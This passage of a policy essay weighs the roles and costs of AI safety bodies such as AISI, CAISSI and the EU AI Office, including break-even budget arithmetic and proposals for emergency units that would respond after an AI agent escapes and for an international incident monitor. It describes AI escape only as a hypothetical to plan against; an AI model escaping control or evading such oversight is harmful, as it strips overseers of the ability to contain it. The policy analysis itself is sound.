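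For advanced AI, this makes a permanent evaluator a better choice than a body that only waits. But evaluation maintains only some of the skills needed in an emergency. A tester practises provoking a model into bad behaviour under controlled conditions. After an escape, an investigator has to reconstruct what an agent did from computer logs, preserve the evidence and question employees with their lawyers present. The OPCW has the same difficulty with inspectors who know commercial chemical plants but not old munitions.

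Evaluation isn't a sanction either. A developer may fix a fault simply because somebody has shown it to them, so the Mint columnist goes too far in asking what the point is of monitoring dangerous technology "if you can't stop it from being built". But a friendly report may achieve very little where fixing the fault would delay an important launch. It would be sensible for AISI to keep its cooperative relationship with developers, and for a separate regulator to have the power to act on findings that a developer ignores. The two would have to agree in advance which findings AISI must pass on, or developers would stop sharing information with AISI.

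Self-justification drift would look different in an evaluator than in an idle inspectorate. An evaluator's managers have enough work that they don't need to invent any, but they do need to protect their access to models. An evaluator that depends on developers' goodwill has a reason to describe serious faults gently and to praise developers who cooperate. It could also choose tests that produce striking results, or count the models it has tested without checking whether developers changed them as a result. Readers of its reports might notice that it never advises against a release.

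Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who write in a personal capacity, want AISI to take on more. They suggest that it help British AI testing companies become trusted suppliers and help set the standards those companies must meet to win government contracts. Part of their reasoning is that the institute can no longer take its access to new models for granted. This resembles the familiar pattern of an organisation finding a new goal as its old one becomes harder to pursue. But they handle that danger well. They say that widening the remit would require a deliberate political decision, suggest that a separate accreditation service certify the companies, and warn against overstretching AISI's technical staff.

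The earlier tests for drift would help the government judge the proposal. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that no other public body is better placed to do the work, but the government should ask somebody with no stake in AISI's future whether that is true. It should also find out whether the same people would have to write standards for suppliers and examine a dangerous model at two days' notice.

Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warns the AI Office against putting all its effort into hacking and loss of control because they make headlines. But the Office could also neglect those risks. Since 2 December 2026 it has shared responsibility with national authorities for enforcing a ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports.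 People can use a complaint tool to report systems within the Office's remit. The harm is common and real, so handling these complaints isn't drift, but they could easily fill the time of any staff whom managers haven't reserved for rarer dangers.

### What £66 million has to achieve

If AISI guards against a disaster that would do £50 billion of harm, it has to lower the yearly chance of that disaster by 0.13 percentage points to justify its £66 million a year under the break-even rule. That is equivalent to preventing one disaster about every 760 years. If the harm is only £5 billion, it has to prevent one about every 76 years. Nobody has a reliable figure for either the harm or the chance, so these results show only what AISI's supporters have to believe.

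CAISSI's $10 million a year is easier to justify. It would break even by preventing one $50 billion disaster every 5,000 years. This is only weak support for the center, because a body with a small budget is easy to ignore, and one whose findings nobody has to read might not prevent any disasters.

Raising CAISSI's regular budget to the British level would cost roughly $78 million more a year. To justify that, the increase would have to lower the yearly chance of the same disaster by another 0.16 percentage points. Cutting the air marshals' 2023 budget by about a tenth would nearly pay for the increase. The last part of that budget seems to achieve little, so the exchange looks attractive, but only if somebody with authority acts on what CAISSI finds.

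The center had about $15 million for 2026, including half of a $10 million loan, and Congress has considered two proposals to increase its funding. According to Transformer's account in July, a bill called the AI Security and Innovation Act would raise it to $20 million, the most that congressional budget rules allowed at the time, and write the center's role into law. A more ambitious draft would authorise $100 million and let the center license private auditors, although developers wouldn't have to follow the auditors' advice. Writing the center's role into law may matter more than the money, because agencies created by statute tend to last longer, as Lewis found, and a director with legal duties is harder to ignore.

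Britain has a different reason to hesitate, since most of the harm AISI might prevent would fall on other countries. Britain accounts for around 3% of the world economy, so if a disaster caused by an American model did £1 trillion of damage worldwide, Britain might bear £30 billion of it. AISI would then be worth its cost to the world if it prevented one such disaster every 15,000 years, but to British taxpayers alone only if it prevented one about every 450 years. Both rates might be achievable, but the gap is a good argument for sharing the cost with other countries, which also benefit when AISI finds a fault.

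### Emergency teams and an international monitor

An emergency unit for AI would respond in the hours and days after an escape. It could have a small permanent staff and a group of reservists, as in the ALERT proposal. The unit would warn organisations under attack, ask cloud companies to shut down the agents' servers and copy the logs before anyone could alter them.

The main objection to an outside response unit is that, in the first few hours of an escape, the developer's engineers know the system and can usually stop it sooner than any official. But their mistakes may have caused the escape, so somebody else should secure the evidence. Staffing the unit is also difficult, because many of the best specialists work for developers. If its roster relied on them, the unit would send employees of one company to investigate a rival, or have nobody available if the problem affected several companies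 at once. The unit also can't respond to an escape that nobody has noticed.

A small unit inside an existing evaluator, with reservists from universities and security firms, would avoid much of the cost. If five people on call cost £1 million a year and their quick response saved £200 million in an emergency, they would break even with one emergency every 200 years. But the evaluator would have to keep those five free of routine work and give them a legal right to enter a developer's premises and read its logs, since otherwise the developer could keep them out.

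Proposals for an international body are further from agreement. Uuk reports that Finland and Norway have led an initiative for a body to monitor AI safety, which 20 other countries have signed, with the EU's support. Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI, and the open letter to EU leaders asks them to back it. In November, after Democrats won both chambers of the US Congress, the EU renewed its efforts to reach a global agreement. The Trump administration opposes international regulation, and the president has called the existential risks of AI a "hoax".

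Schwab and colleagues set out two objections from researchers who doubt such a body can work. Wilkinson and others at Chatham House argue that meaningful coordination is impossible while private companies hold the data on what models can do, rival powers refuse binding commitments and international institutions can't enforce anything. They think coordination will become feasible only after an AI crisis that crosses borders, and only where it can build on existing institutions. Anton Leicht thinks no international instrument can bind an American government that treats control over AI development as a strategic necessity. He thinks other countries should concentrate on how people use AI models within their borders.

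Both objections are strong against a body that would inspect American developers. Such a body could end up like the CTBTO's inspection division, rehearsing for decades while it waits for the country whose consent it needs most. Schwab and colleagues answer that governments can close many gaps in their own laws before they reach any international agreement. Only 22% of the provisions they identified in twenty jurisdictions were in binding law, so governments still have much to do domestically.

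The objections are weaker against a body that only collects information. The CTBTO's sensors operate every day even though it can't send inspectors. A monitor for AI could begin by combining the incident reports that developers already have to send to the EU and California, and will soon have to send to New York. It could count the small incidents and near misses that no single government adds up, and warn its members when the same weakness appeared in several countries. Members would have to change their laws to share confidential reports, which is difficult but doesn't require the United States to sign on. Inspections could come later, if a serious crisis made the larger powers willing to accept them.
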